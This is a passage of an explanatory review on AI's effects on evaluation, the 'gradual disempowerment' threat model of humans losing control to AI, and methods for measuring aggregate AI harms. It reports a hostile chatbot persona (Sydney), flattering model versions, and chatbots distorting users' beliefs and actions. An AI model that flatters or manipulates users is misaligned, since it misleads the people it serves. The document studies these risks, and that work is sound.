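Naito supports this reasoning with evidence from patents, where applicants list the "claims" they want the patent to protect. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions of inventions have grown longer for two decades where fees apply to claims but hardly to length. These are responses to fees, so they are only indirect evidence about caps. A denser submission can also be an improvement, for example if an author combines two thin papers into one good one.

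Hiring more reviewers helps only briefly if the work keeps growing at a steady rate. At 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers is enough for only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes combining a cap with a score based on several features, such as the number of pages, references and figures. Submissions with a high score would face an extra cost. Naito forecasts that this would delay overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. But the forecast rests on assumed growth rates, and most of the advantage disappears if authors learn to get around the score within about six years.

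### What the old friction kept out

Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, collects evidence on 50 kinds of communication, from cover letters and grant proposals to patent applications and dating-app messages. He argues that the effort required of senders served as a filter by limiting how much arrived and showing who was serious, so organisations could manage without a better one. He rates the evidence as varying in quality and considers the study by Cui and colleagues the best in the collection. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*, he adds that in fields such as law, one side's use of AI can force the other to match it, so the total amount of work grows.

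But the old filter also kept out capable people. Suppose 5 of the 20 strong applicants in the earlier example write in a second language, so a tailored letter costs them £120 as well. Before AI, they don't write one. The other 15 strong applicants get contracts, and the last 5 contracts go at random to the 85 people without tailored letters, who each have a 6 per cent chance. When AI writes everyone's letter, every applicant has a 20 per cent chance. This improves the odds for the five second-language applicants, but the other strong applicants were previously certain of a contract.

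Some evidence supports this reply. In the admissions study, essays by international applicants improved most. Wang and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints in which AI feedback led more authors to revise their papers within a month, especially those with less access to established feedback networks. But better writing doesn't guarantee better treatment. International applicants also used AI most, so if admissions officers do penalise its use, they mainly penalise the applicants whose essays it helped most.

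Narayanan's argument and the reply can both be right. A letter can help employers choose better on average and still exclude people who find writing unusually hard. Whether losing the letter does harm therefore depends on what evaluators use instead.

### Substitutes, and whom they favour

On Freelancer.com, employers began to rely more on workers' track records. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and hearing back from an employer rose by 22 per cent. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation one standard deviation better was worth as much as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT and a $46 lower bid by 2024. This favours established workers and can create an amplifying feedback loop, because people need a good record to get jobs and need jobs to build a record. Track records may also be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation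 and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability between workers, though this may be too low because their model infers ability partly from the effort people put into applications.

Interviews let an evaluator ask follow-up questions that a prepared text doesn't cover. But they favour people who speak fluently, stay calm with strangers and can attend at the set time. They also take the evaluator's time, and an employer with 63 applicants cannot interview them all. The employer must use some other signal to choose whom to interview, so interviews alone don't solve the problem of newcomers without a record.

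Supervised work, such as a timed essay or a trial task, is closer to the skill the evaluator wants to measure. But it favours people who work quickly under pressure and can spare the time, and it may disadvantage people with disabilities or caring duties unless the evaluator makes allowances. A test without AI can also measure the wrong thing if the job allows AI. An evaluator could instead watch how applicants use AI. Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer revising an AI draft. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points, equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters.

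Journals can ask for the research record as well as the paper. In a controlled study that Wang and colleagues cite, access to code, logs and records of each run raised the accuracy of audits from 55 to 82 per cent. Asking for these records favours researchers whose work produces them digitally and who have the time or staff to organise them.

Evaluators could also bring back friction on purpose. Naito considers, but does not recommend, making people wait at an office for two hours or more, with their identity checked, before an unusually long document or one beyond their allowance could join the queue for review. Anyone could still file at any time. The wait would discourage mass submissions, but it would not help evaluators judge ability, because strong and weak applicants can wait equally well. It would also favour people with free time who live near an office, or who can pay someone to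 wait for them.

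## Could many small effects add up to a lasting loss of human influence?

An employer that learns little from cover letters still needs workers, and a journal still needs authors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if institutions stopped needing people. They argue that many separate decisions to hand work to AI could leave humanity unable to command resources or shape its future, even if no AI system ever sought power. Their argument has five premises:

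1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, consent and attention.
2. AI can increasingly take over what people contribute.
3. Competition rewards the companies and states that let it.
4. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to correct the others.
5. Past some point, people can't win their influence back.

The loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people might be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In an absolute loss, they would struggle to afford land, energy or food, because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably. A relative loss would be harder to notice, since economic growth would still look healthy.

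### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people gives people more influence than deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limits the damage they can do before they die out.

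States that live on oil offer a partial test of the idea that governments listen to citizens because they need their taxes. If the idea is right, oil money should make governments listen less. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no such effect. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the data and found that the effect depended on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries, and from 1940 to 1980 oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. Then governments nationalised the industry. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. The timing suggests that oil hindered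 democracy once the state collected the money.

But Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that this pattern comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and oil may even have helped some new democracies last. Smith and Waldner attribute the differences to each country's institutions and political alliances. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out that Norway remained a democracy and invests its oil revenue in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens.

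The historical evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument needs. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes can ignore them more easily, but strong institutions can prevent this. The comparison between oil and AI is also loose, because every oil state has still needed people to do work that AI could take over, such as patrolling streets and processing benefit claims. No historical case therefore shows what happens when a state needs people for almost nothing.

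In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that states have looked after their people partly because they feared revolt. In this account, advanced economies built welfare states after the industrial revolution to prevent socialist uprisings. If AI replaced both workers and soldiers, elites would benefit less from public education and could end it with less fear of revolt. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

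### Does competition force full replacement?

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all mental work, which would leave fewer jobs to move to. They also describe a self-reinforcing loop that can start before AI is able to do a job. If students expect AI to do the job, fewer of them train for it, and employers who can't find trained people have more reason to automate.

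Suppose it costs each of two insurers £20 to handle a claim if an employee checks the AI's decision, and £12 if nobody does. If only one insurer keeps the check, it has to charge more and loses customers. A law requiring the check removes this disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones. It also gives both insurers a reason to spend as little as possible on the check, until it consists of an employee clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day. Kulveit and colleagues accept that rules can slow the replacement of people by AI, but they expect companies to look for ways around costly rules and doubt that such rules would last without international agreement.

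In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that competition gives owners a reason to hand over work to AI, but not the profits. An owner could tell an AI system to earn as much as possible, never check its decisions and still collect the money. Davidson also expects the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies to see the danger and agree on limits, because they deal with one another repeatedly and AI could help them negotiate.

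One of the paper's co-authors replied that cooperating parties would have to bargain over the gains, with no obviously correct way to divide them. Leaders might also accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a century and then leaves their AI in charge, and rivals would have to accept similar deals to keep up. This reply shows how coordination could fail, but not that it would. The pressure to automate tasks is easy to explain, but the pressure to give up final authority depends on how much an owner gains from it.

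### Can people keep influence without work?

*Resolving the automation paradox* shows that workers' share of income can fall without their wages falling. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 300 and the workers' share falls to 30 per cent, they receive 90. Their income has then risen by half, but the income of capital owners has risen from 40 to 210. If workers own little of the capital, the people who do own it have far more money that they could use to influence politics.

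Davidson argues that humans as a whole could keep their economic power even if wages disappeared. Income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI advisers could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson expects wealth to stay with humans but become extremely concentrated. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI does what they want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues other aims.

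Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true today. Another reply, written on Kulveit's behalf, was that people who lose their savings today can still earn a wage. If they couldn't, a single change in the law could leave them with nothing.

Capital may also come to depend less on ordinary people's savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) develops a theory of the point at which automation can fund its own expansion, and treats this separately from the point at which automation no longer requires human workers. Workers could therefore become less important as savers while they still have jobs.

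People can keep a legal title after losing real control. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how it is spent. A commenter objected that British kings' loss of power was not a quiet drift, since Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings had good reason to yield. The example is therefore better evidence that formal power can become empty than that its holders don't notice this happening.

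Voting might protect people who have no work, but they would have to rely on it constantly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the paper's co-author David Duvenaud suggests that people living on a state income would become full-time activists, because lobbying for larger payments would be their only way to get ahead. Davidson proposes giving everyone a stake in the economy and letting them spend only the returns, so their income would not depend on a new political decision each year, although a later government could still take the stake away.

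Money may also be a poor replacement for what people get from work. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from turning to populist parties, and considers whether these workers miss the status or purpose of a job. Their shift also suggests that people with less economic power can still punish governments by voting against them.

Davidson and Kulveit disagree mainly about whether a small group at the top would keep control. Davidson accepts that the process could disempower everyone else, so the dispute matters less to most citizens than it seems.

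### Can one part of society rescue another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI weakened workers and the state responded by taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read and believe. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay by Kulveit, compares such proposals to a shell game because each expert expects protection to come from a system that someone else studies, although AI weakens all these systems at once.

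Culture is the hardest of these systems to assess. Davidson expects people with money to pay for films, news and AI companions that are good for them, and others to copy those who are visibly doing well. Kulveit responds that culture shapes what people want, so their choices are not an independent check on it. For example, someone who has spent years talking to an AI companion may sincerely vote to give such companions legal rights. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that vote reflects manipulation or a considered change of mind.

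But links between systems do not always make matters worse. Davidson asks why the economy, state and culture should not help keep one another in good order, given that they start out serving people fairly well. The arithmetic of linked groups supports this possibility, because a link that passes on a loss of influence can also pass on a gain. The fourth premise therefore depends on the third, since losses outweigh gains only if something, such as competition, keeps pushing in that direction and the links are strong enough to overcome people's resistance.

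In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that reinforces the danger and leaving out organised opposition and conflict. This is slightly overstated, since they do discuss regulation and protest but expect both to weaken. For example, a state with AI surveillance could break up a protest before it grew. It therefore matters whether people resist while resistance still works. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could by itself cause a sudden social upheaval, after which the trend might speed up, split or reverse. That makes a steady loss of human influence less plausible, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict.

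### Could personal agents strengthen citizens?

Kulveit and colleagues' possible remedies include AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. A tenant's delegate could read a 300-page housing bill overnight, find the clause that abolishes the right to repairs and contact other tenants whose homes are damp. Davidson thinks many oversight problems could disappear if everyone had such a delegate.

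But the agent would have to be loyal to the tenant, and companies may earn more from one that flatters. Davidson imagines such a market, in which truthful AI exists but few people want to hear from it. Officials' own agents also pose a risk. A minister may end up just signing what the ministry's AI produces if it serves the institution, while an AI that serves the minister personally could help one person take over the state.

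Even a loyal agent can improve people's arguments without giving them more leverage. It can tell a landlord that 400 tenants will withhold their rent, which is a serious threat as long as the landlord needs the rent. If the landlord could earn more by turning the flats into a data centre, he would have little reason to give in. Agents could help most while people still have something to withhold, perhaps by helping them secure legal rights and a share of ownership.

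Delegating decisions to AI is not necessarily a loss of human influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Davidson thinks it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent and better motivated than people. Anyone who accepts this would focus on protecting people's ability to change an agent's goals or take a decision back.

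### When does a slow change become irreversible?

Suppose someone could score the public's influence over a government from 0 to 100. Each year competition removes 4 points, while voters, courts and unions win back a tenth of whatever influence people still have:

next score = current score − 4 + 0.1 × current score

At 40, the loss and the recovery cancel out. A score of 50 rises to 51 after one year and 52.1 after two, while a score of 30 falls to 29 and then 27.9. Near the threshold of 40, the score changes slowly at first, whether it is rising from 41 or falling from 39. A score that starts at 39 is still above 37 after ten years, but if nobody intervenes it reaches zero in the 39th year. The speed of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it will reverse.

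Below 40, the decline continues on its own, but people can still stop it. If the score is 30 and a treaty halves the competitive pressure to 2 points a year, the threshold drops to 20 and influence recovers. At a score of 10, the same treaty comes too late, because people win back only 1 point a year while losing 2. At 0, they win back nothing even if the pressure ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. An ombudsman's office that replaced its caseworkers with AI agents last year can hire them back. After thirty years, it may find nobody who knows the work and no official with the authority to order the change.

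The numbers in this example are invented, and real influence has no single score. Kulveit and colleagues treat the location of any real thresholds as an open research question.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and the same rule helps to explain the difference. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of trust, which weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. In the example, a society at 80 that loses 10 points in a shock drops to 70 and recovers, but one that earlier disruptions have worn down to 45 drops to 35 and keeps falling.

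Gradual disempowerment builds up slowly, like an accumulative risk, but it needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. People could lose the ability to change course even while trains ran on time and incomes rose. Preparing for shocks helps against the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, but it would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

### Which links have researchers observed?

Companies are delegating more tasks to AI, but people often remain in charge of the result. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies. In the uses of AI that the report examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, but the skills they needed didn't change consistently. These findings are evidence that people's work is changing, but not that they are losing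 authority.

Supervision could still become a formality. EconoTimes also reports a warning by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long use of automation may weaken the skills they need to supervise it. Their work is a position paper, so these effects are plausible but not measured.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests how such individual effects might reach the wider economy. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone long before independent agents outcompete both. If these users take on distorted beliefs or values that are not really their own, a growing amount of important work could reflect those distortions. The study distinguishes this harm to users from the lasting, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the claim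 that one would lead to the other is still a prediction.

There is less evidence on workers' bargaining power. After ChatGPT appeared, cover letters became less useful to freelance programmers, but employers hired about as many people as before. This changed how workers compete with one another, but it doesn't show that employers needed them less. If AI were reducing workers' bargaining power, their pay, working conditions or strike results would get worse, and the decline would be larger where AI can do the work.

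People still make most of the final decisions in government. Australia's workplace tribunal, for example, does not allow generative AI to be used for decisions under its main legislation. No state yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI, so the argument that governments will represent people less if they rely less on taxing them still depends on the comparison with oil-rich states.

A small example of a complete loop comes from culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts became part of the training data for new models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour even in other companies' models. The harm was minor, and people noticed the loop and weakened it, as companies usually adjust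 their public models to suppress the persona.

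## Why are accumulated effects hard to measure, and which methods can help?

Studies of AI agents usually compare people who use a system with people who don't. This comparison measures the system's effect on a whole population only if one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this interference. Interference is normal wherever people compete for something scarce, such as jobs, court time or a caseworker's attention.

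### A gain that disappears when everyone has it

Suppose 100 equally good applicants seek 10 jobs. Researchers give 50 of the applicants, chosen at random, an agent that finds vacancies and writes applications. Those with the agent then have a 15 per cent chance of getting a job and the others have a 5 per cent chance, so the trial shows a gain of 10 percentage points. But the total is still 10 jobs, with an average of 7.5 going to users and 2.5 to the others. If all 100 applicants use the agent, everyone's chance returns to 10 per cent.

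The gain also depends on how many rivals have the agent. If a user is always three times as likely as a non-user to get a job, the chances are as follows.

| Applicants with the agent | A user's chance | A non-user's chance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 25 | 20% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 50 | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 75 | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | – | 10% |

The smallest trial therefore finds the largest gain, although the agent never adds a job.

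Researchers describe such cases with potential outcomes, the results a person would have under different conditions, of which only one ever happens. Let zᵢ be 1 if applicant i uses the agent and 0 if not, and let z₋ᵢ stand for the choices of everyone else. Applicant i's outcome is then Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ). Writing **1** when everyone else uses the agent and **0** when nobody else does, we can define the three effects for one person:

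- Direct effect: Yᵢ(1, z₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, z₋ᵢ), with the others' choices held fixed.
- Spillover effect: Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(zᵢ, **0**), with the person's own choice held fixed.
- Total effect: Yᵢ(1, **1**) − Yᵢ(0, **0**).

The total effect is the direct effect of being the only user plus the spillover on a user when everyone else joins. In the job example, a lone user's chance rises from 10 to 29.4 per cent, then falls back to 10 as the others adopt the agent, so the total effect is 19.4 − 19.4 = 0 percentage points. Researchers running an ordinary trial assume that other people's use of the agent (z₋ᵢ) makes no difference to a user's outcome, which would make the direct and total effects the same. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) points out that a programme with a positive direct effect can still do harm overall, and that estimating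 the spillover on people who miss out would reveal this.

Spillovers can also make a trial understate an effect. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares a teenager who quits social media alone to someone who quits smoking in a building full of smokers, where the other residents' smoke still does damage. Trials in which a few people quit for a few weeks measure a "local" effect, but the public argument is about the "global" effect of nearly every teenager joining. Researchers can recruit one pupil per school so that participants don't influence one another, but each participant's friends still use social media.

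The same distinction matters for very large trials. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments with seven uses of generative AI at an online retailer, ranging from 30,000 subjects to as many as 13 million. It argues that interference was probably small because the treated users were a small fraction of the platform's users. That is a good reason to trust the comparison within each experiment, but it doesn't show what would happen if every shopper and every competing shop had the same tools. In the job example, the gain looks largest when the treated share is small.

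### Other obstacles

Interference would be easier to handle if some places had no AI. Chatbots became available almost everywhere at once, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group for the American courts. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running their chatbot trial in a Sichuan hospital with mostly rural patients, 44 per cent of them farmers, who had little experience of digital technology. Few people in the control group are likely to have consulted another chatbot. But patients who are used to asking chatbots for advice might respond differently.

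Researchers can instead ask current users to stop. But as Felton argues for social media, quitting doesn't necessarily undo the effects of joining, because habits can outlast the technology. For example, a tenant who learned from an assistant to keep a dated log of repair requests may still keep one after quitting. A trial of quitting would then find almost no effect on the tenant's record-keeping, even though the habit came from the assistant.

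Models and rules also change during a study. A six-month study of ChatGPT in 2025 could have included the few days in April when an unusually flattering version was in use. Such a study estimates the average effect of the different versions, weighted by how much participants used each one. That average is still meaningful, but it may not describe any version people can still use when the results come out.

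Some outcomes take longer than a trial to become clear. In the hospital, part of the increase in tests continued after the experiment ended, but the reduction in prescriptions faded. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, argue that many harms from long-term use emerge gradually and that assessments before release or at fixed intervals can miss them. They recommend combining long-term studies with interviews and close observation. Their evidence comes from a workshop of 13 specialists, so it is more useful for deciding what to study than for estimating how common the harms are.

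Several causes may act at once and strengthen each other. Suppose rising rents alone would add 100 complaints to the housing ombudsman's workload and AI assistants alone would add another 100, but together they add 400, because more tenants have a reason to complain and an easy way to do it. Removing either cause would eliminate 300 of those complaints, so there is no single correct share of the increase to attribute to AI. A trial can estimate how many complaints assistants add under present conditions, but not what caused the growth of the past three years.

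Finally, researchers detect AI in text more easily than in actions. Case collections, such as the dataset on agentic flooding, therefore probably include too many services that receive long letters and too few that receive short forms.

### Randomising how many people use an agent

The most direct solution is to vary both the share of people who use an agent and which people use it. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) describes the standard two-stage design, which Hudgens and Halloran introduced in 2008. Researchers first assign groups, such as towns, different shares of people to treat. They then choose at random who in each group gets the treatment.

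Comparing treated and untreated people in one town gives the direct effect at that town's level of use. Comparing untreated people there with people in towns with no treatment gives the spillover. Comparing fully treated towns with untreated ones gives the total effect. The design requires partial interference, which here means people can affect others in their own town but not in other towns.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this method to study a real version of the job example, though without AI. The programme they studied helped young, educated job seekers in France find work. The researchers randomly set the share of job seekers offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent in each of 235 local labour markets. After eight months, people offered help were significantly more likely than others to have found a stable job.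 But the gains didn't last, and the researchers found that they came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who didn't get the help, especially in weak labour markets. A trial in a single town could have missed that loss. Overall, the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

The hospital experiment is the nearest equivalent with a language model. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 117 doctors to a group in which half of the patients who booked online could use the chatbot, and 62 doctors to a group in which none could. Patients without access had similar outcomes in both groups, so the researchers detected no spillover through the doctors. This also makes the main result more credible, because comparing patients of the same doctor would have understated the chatbot's effect if doctors had changed how they treated everyone.

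If an unused link changes nothing, the 4.6-point fall in prescriptions came entirely from the 17 per cent of patients who used the chatbot when offered it. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives a fall of about 27 points among those users. Prescriptions would not necessarily fall by 27 points if everyone used the chatbot, because the people who chose to use it were younger and more often employed than the rest, and the trial did not vary the share of patients offered it.

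Many populations don't divide into separate groups. If researchers assign agents to people in a network by coin flip, they will hardly ever see the conditions that matter most, in which all or none of a person's contacts have an agent. For someone with 10 contacts, each of these conditions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) analyses this problem, which grows exponentially with the number of contacts, and proposes choosing people who share no contacts, then giving agents to all or none of each person's contacts. This makes the sample smaller, because only the chosen people count towards the estimate.

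Group trials also depend on group members complying. Felton, who suggests such trials for studying widespread access to generative AI, cites one in which researchers asked groups to deactivate social media. Only about a third of the other members of each participant's group did so. Even a perfect trial across towns would miss a change that reaches every town at once, such as a new national rule.

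### Introducing an agent in stages

A researcher with only one population can raise the share of users step by step, without needing to know who competes with whom. Suppose a job centre gives the agent to a random 10 per cent of applicants in January, 25 per cent in March and 50 per cent in May. Under the assumptions of the job example, users' lead over non-users shrinks from about 17 percentage points to 13 and then 10, while the average chance for all applicants stays at 10 per cent. A line through those averages is flat, so extending it to 100 per cent use correctly predicts no total effect.

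The prediction for full use is still an extrapolation, and it will be wrong if something new happens once use passes a threshold, for example if employers stop reading cover letters. The agent can also seem to have created jobs when employers hire more people in May for seasonal reasons. Introducing it in several towns in a random order helps, because researchers can measure the seasonal change in towns that don't have it yet. But a town that has had the agent for six months may differ from one that has had it for one month, so the analysis has to separate the effect of how many people use the agent from the effect of how long they have had to adapt.

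In practice, AI agents are rarely introduced at random. For example, each software project that Shi and Gong followed chose when to adopt its bot. Laws that take effect on different dates in different places offer a better opportunity to measure effects. Felton suggests using school phone bans and national age limits in this way, but warns that the methods are more credible for short-term effects than for long-term effects. Courts would offer a similar opportunity if they started accepting agents' filings on different dates.

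Institutions add a further complication because the agent is given to one kind of unit, such as tenants, while some outcomes appear in another, such as offices. Statisticians call this a bipartite experiment. *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (2025) addresses cases where only some units are eligible for treatment, which fits an assistant that only tenants with an online account can use.

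### Following the same people for years

A long panel follows the same people over time, so it can show whether an effect grows, fades or survives after people stop using a system. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) follows researchers in the social and behavioural sciences and compares authors whose papers contain typical AI vocabulary with those whose papers don't. The estimated increase in output was about 20 per cent in 2023, 47 per cent in 2024 and 81 per cent in 2025. Papers by AI-assisted authors also appeared in slightly better journals.

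Those figures already allow for one kind of interference, because they exclude comparison authors who had links to future AI users before those users adopted AI. Excluding every comparison author who was linked to an AI user at any time raised the estimates to 25, 51 and 88 per cent. We would expect this increase if some of the benefit had reached AI users' colleagues and narrowed the gap, but the smaller comparison group may also differ in other ways. According to the paper, this check does not bound the size of any spillover.

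Detecting AI use is a larger problem, because authors who remove the words typical of AI count as non-users, and authors who like those words count as users. With a stricter threshold for counting an author as AI-assisted, the estimated increase in publications for 2025 was 59 per cent instead of 81. Authors also chose whether to use AI, and productive ones may have started sooner. Even a perfect estimate for individual authors wouldn't apply to the whole profession, because if journals publish a fixed number of papers, their authors can't all publish 81 per cent more.

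### Asking several systems the same questions

An audit gives several deployed systems the same input and compares their outputs. It can show whether many people are likely to receive advice that leans the same way, which is a condition for small effects to add up across a population.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their hospital's chatbot was unusual by sending patients' opening messages to six widely used models from five developers, with two different sets of instructions. All six models recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 92 to 99 per cent of the replies that mentioned them. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10 to 56 per cent. A patient who switches to another company's chatbot will still be advised to have tests, but may hear much less caution about medicines.

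Chen and colleagues conclude that the caution reflects developers' choices, especially their wish to avoid legal liability, because a neutral summary of medical evidence would not vary so much. The variation does show that the medical evidence alone doesn't determine the answers. It supports the legal motive less strongly, because models could also differ in their training text or in how they phrase a referral. For example, GPT-4o's high rate came partly from sentences such as "the doctor may prescribe", which the classification counted as recommendations.

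An audit measures only what AI systems produce. The audit in this study used just the opening messages, because nobody could reconstruct how a patient would have replied to a different model. To learn whether similar advice changes behaviour, researchers must combine an audit with a trial, as this study did.

### How far can one company move its users?

Researchers can put a number on performative power, a company's ability to steer people. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, they choose a population U, a set F of changes that the company could make, and a measure of distance between outcomes. Let z(u) be what person u does now and z_f(u) what the same person would do after change f. Then

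P = the largest value, over all changes f in F, of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where |U| is the number of people, the sum Σ runs over all of them, and E stands for the expected value. In words, P is the average distance that people would move under the company's most powerful change.

Nobody can test every possible change, but testing one gives a lower bound on a company's performative power. Suppose the company behind a housing assistant makes it suggest mediation before a formal complaint, and the share of tenants who try mediation rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If each tenant's switch counts as a distance of 1, the company's performative power over this choice is at least 0.15.

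Mendler-Dünner and colleagues applied the method to web search, using a browser extension to rearrange results at random. They found that consistently moving the top result down could reduce its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. They then estimated how much of a shopping-comparison site's traffic Google could influence. They assumed that 80 per cent of the site's search visitors come from Google, that 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect for those two positions is 0.8 × 66 per cent. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 per cent. Only the 66 per cent figure comes from the extension, and the rest depend on market data.

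To apply the results of an experiment on some users to everyone, researchers again have to assume that users don't affect one another. That assumption is reasonable for clicks over a few days, because people rarely see each other's clicks, but much less reasonable for job applications or complaints.

Performative power also differs from a total effect because it is based on distances, which can't be negative and so don't cancel out. A change that moved five jobs from one group of applicants to another would count as power, even though total employment stayed the same. The measure also covers only one company at a time. In a simple economic model, two companies with interchangeable services each have no performative power, because users can switch. But if both companies' assistants give the same advice, users who switch still get that advice. The companies' joint influence on a population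 could then be large even though each company's own power is small.

### What conversation logs reveal

AI companies hold more records than any outside trial can collect. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed about 1.5 million conversations held from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. It looked for signs that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

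One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

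"Potential" means that harm could follow. The researchers separately counted conversations with signs that harm had occurred, such as a user sending a message the chatbot had drafted and immediately regretting it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (0.016 to 0.021), but none of distorted value judgements. They think these rates are probably lower bounds, because most people who regret a decision don't return to tell the chatbot.

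The intervals are narrow because the sample is large, and they don't account for errors in the ratings. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a "moderate" case rated "severe" would pass this test. Small errors can greatly distort estimates of rare events. If the model wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, two thirds of the reported figure for beliefs. The filter introduced errors in the other direction by removing about a tenth of the conversations that should have stayed.

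The logs also don't show whether effects accumulate in a person. The researchers rated each conversation separately, so 1,000 severe conversations could belong to 1,000 people who had one each or to 50 people who had 20 each. The two cases call for different remedies. The paper argues that repeated distortions compound as people's choices lead them into situations that don't suit them, but rating conversations separately can't test this.

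The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. But people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Better models could also have produced the trend by giving users fewer ordinary failures to complain about. New Claude models came out around the time of the increase, but it built up over months, which doesn't fit a sudden change in the model alone.

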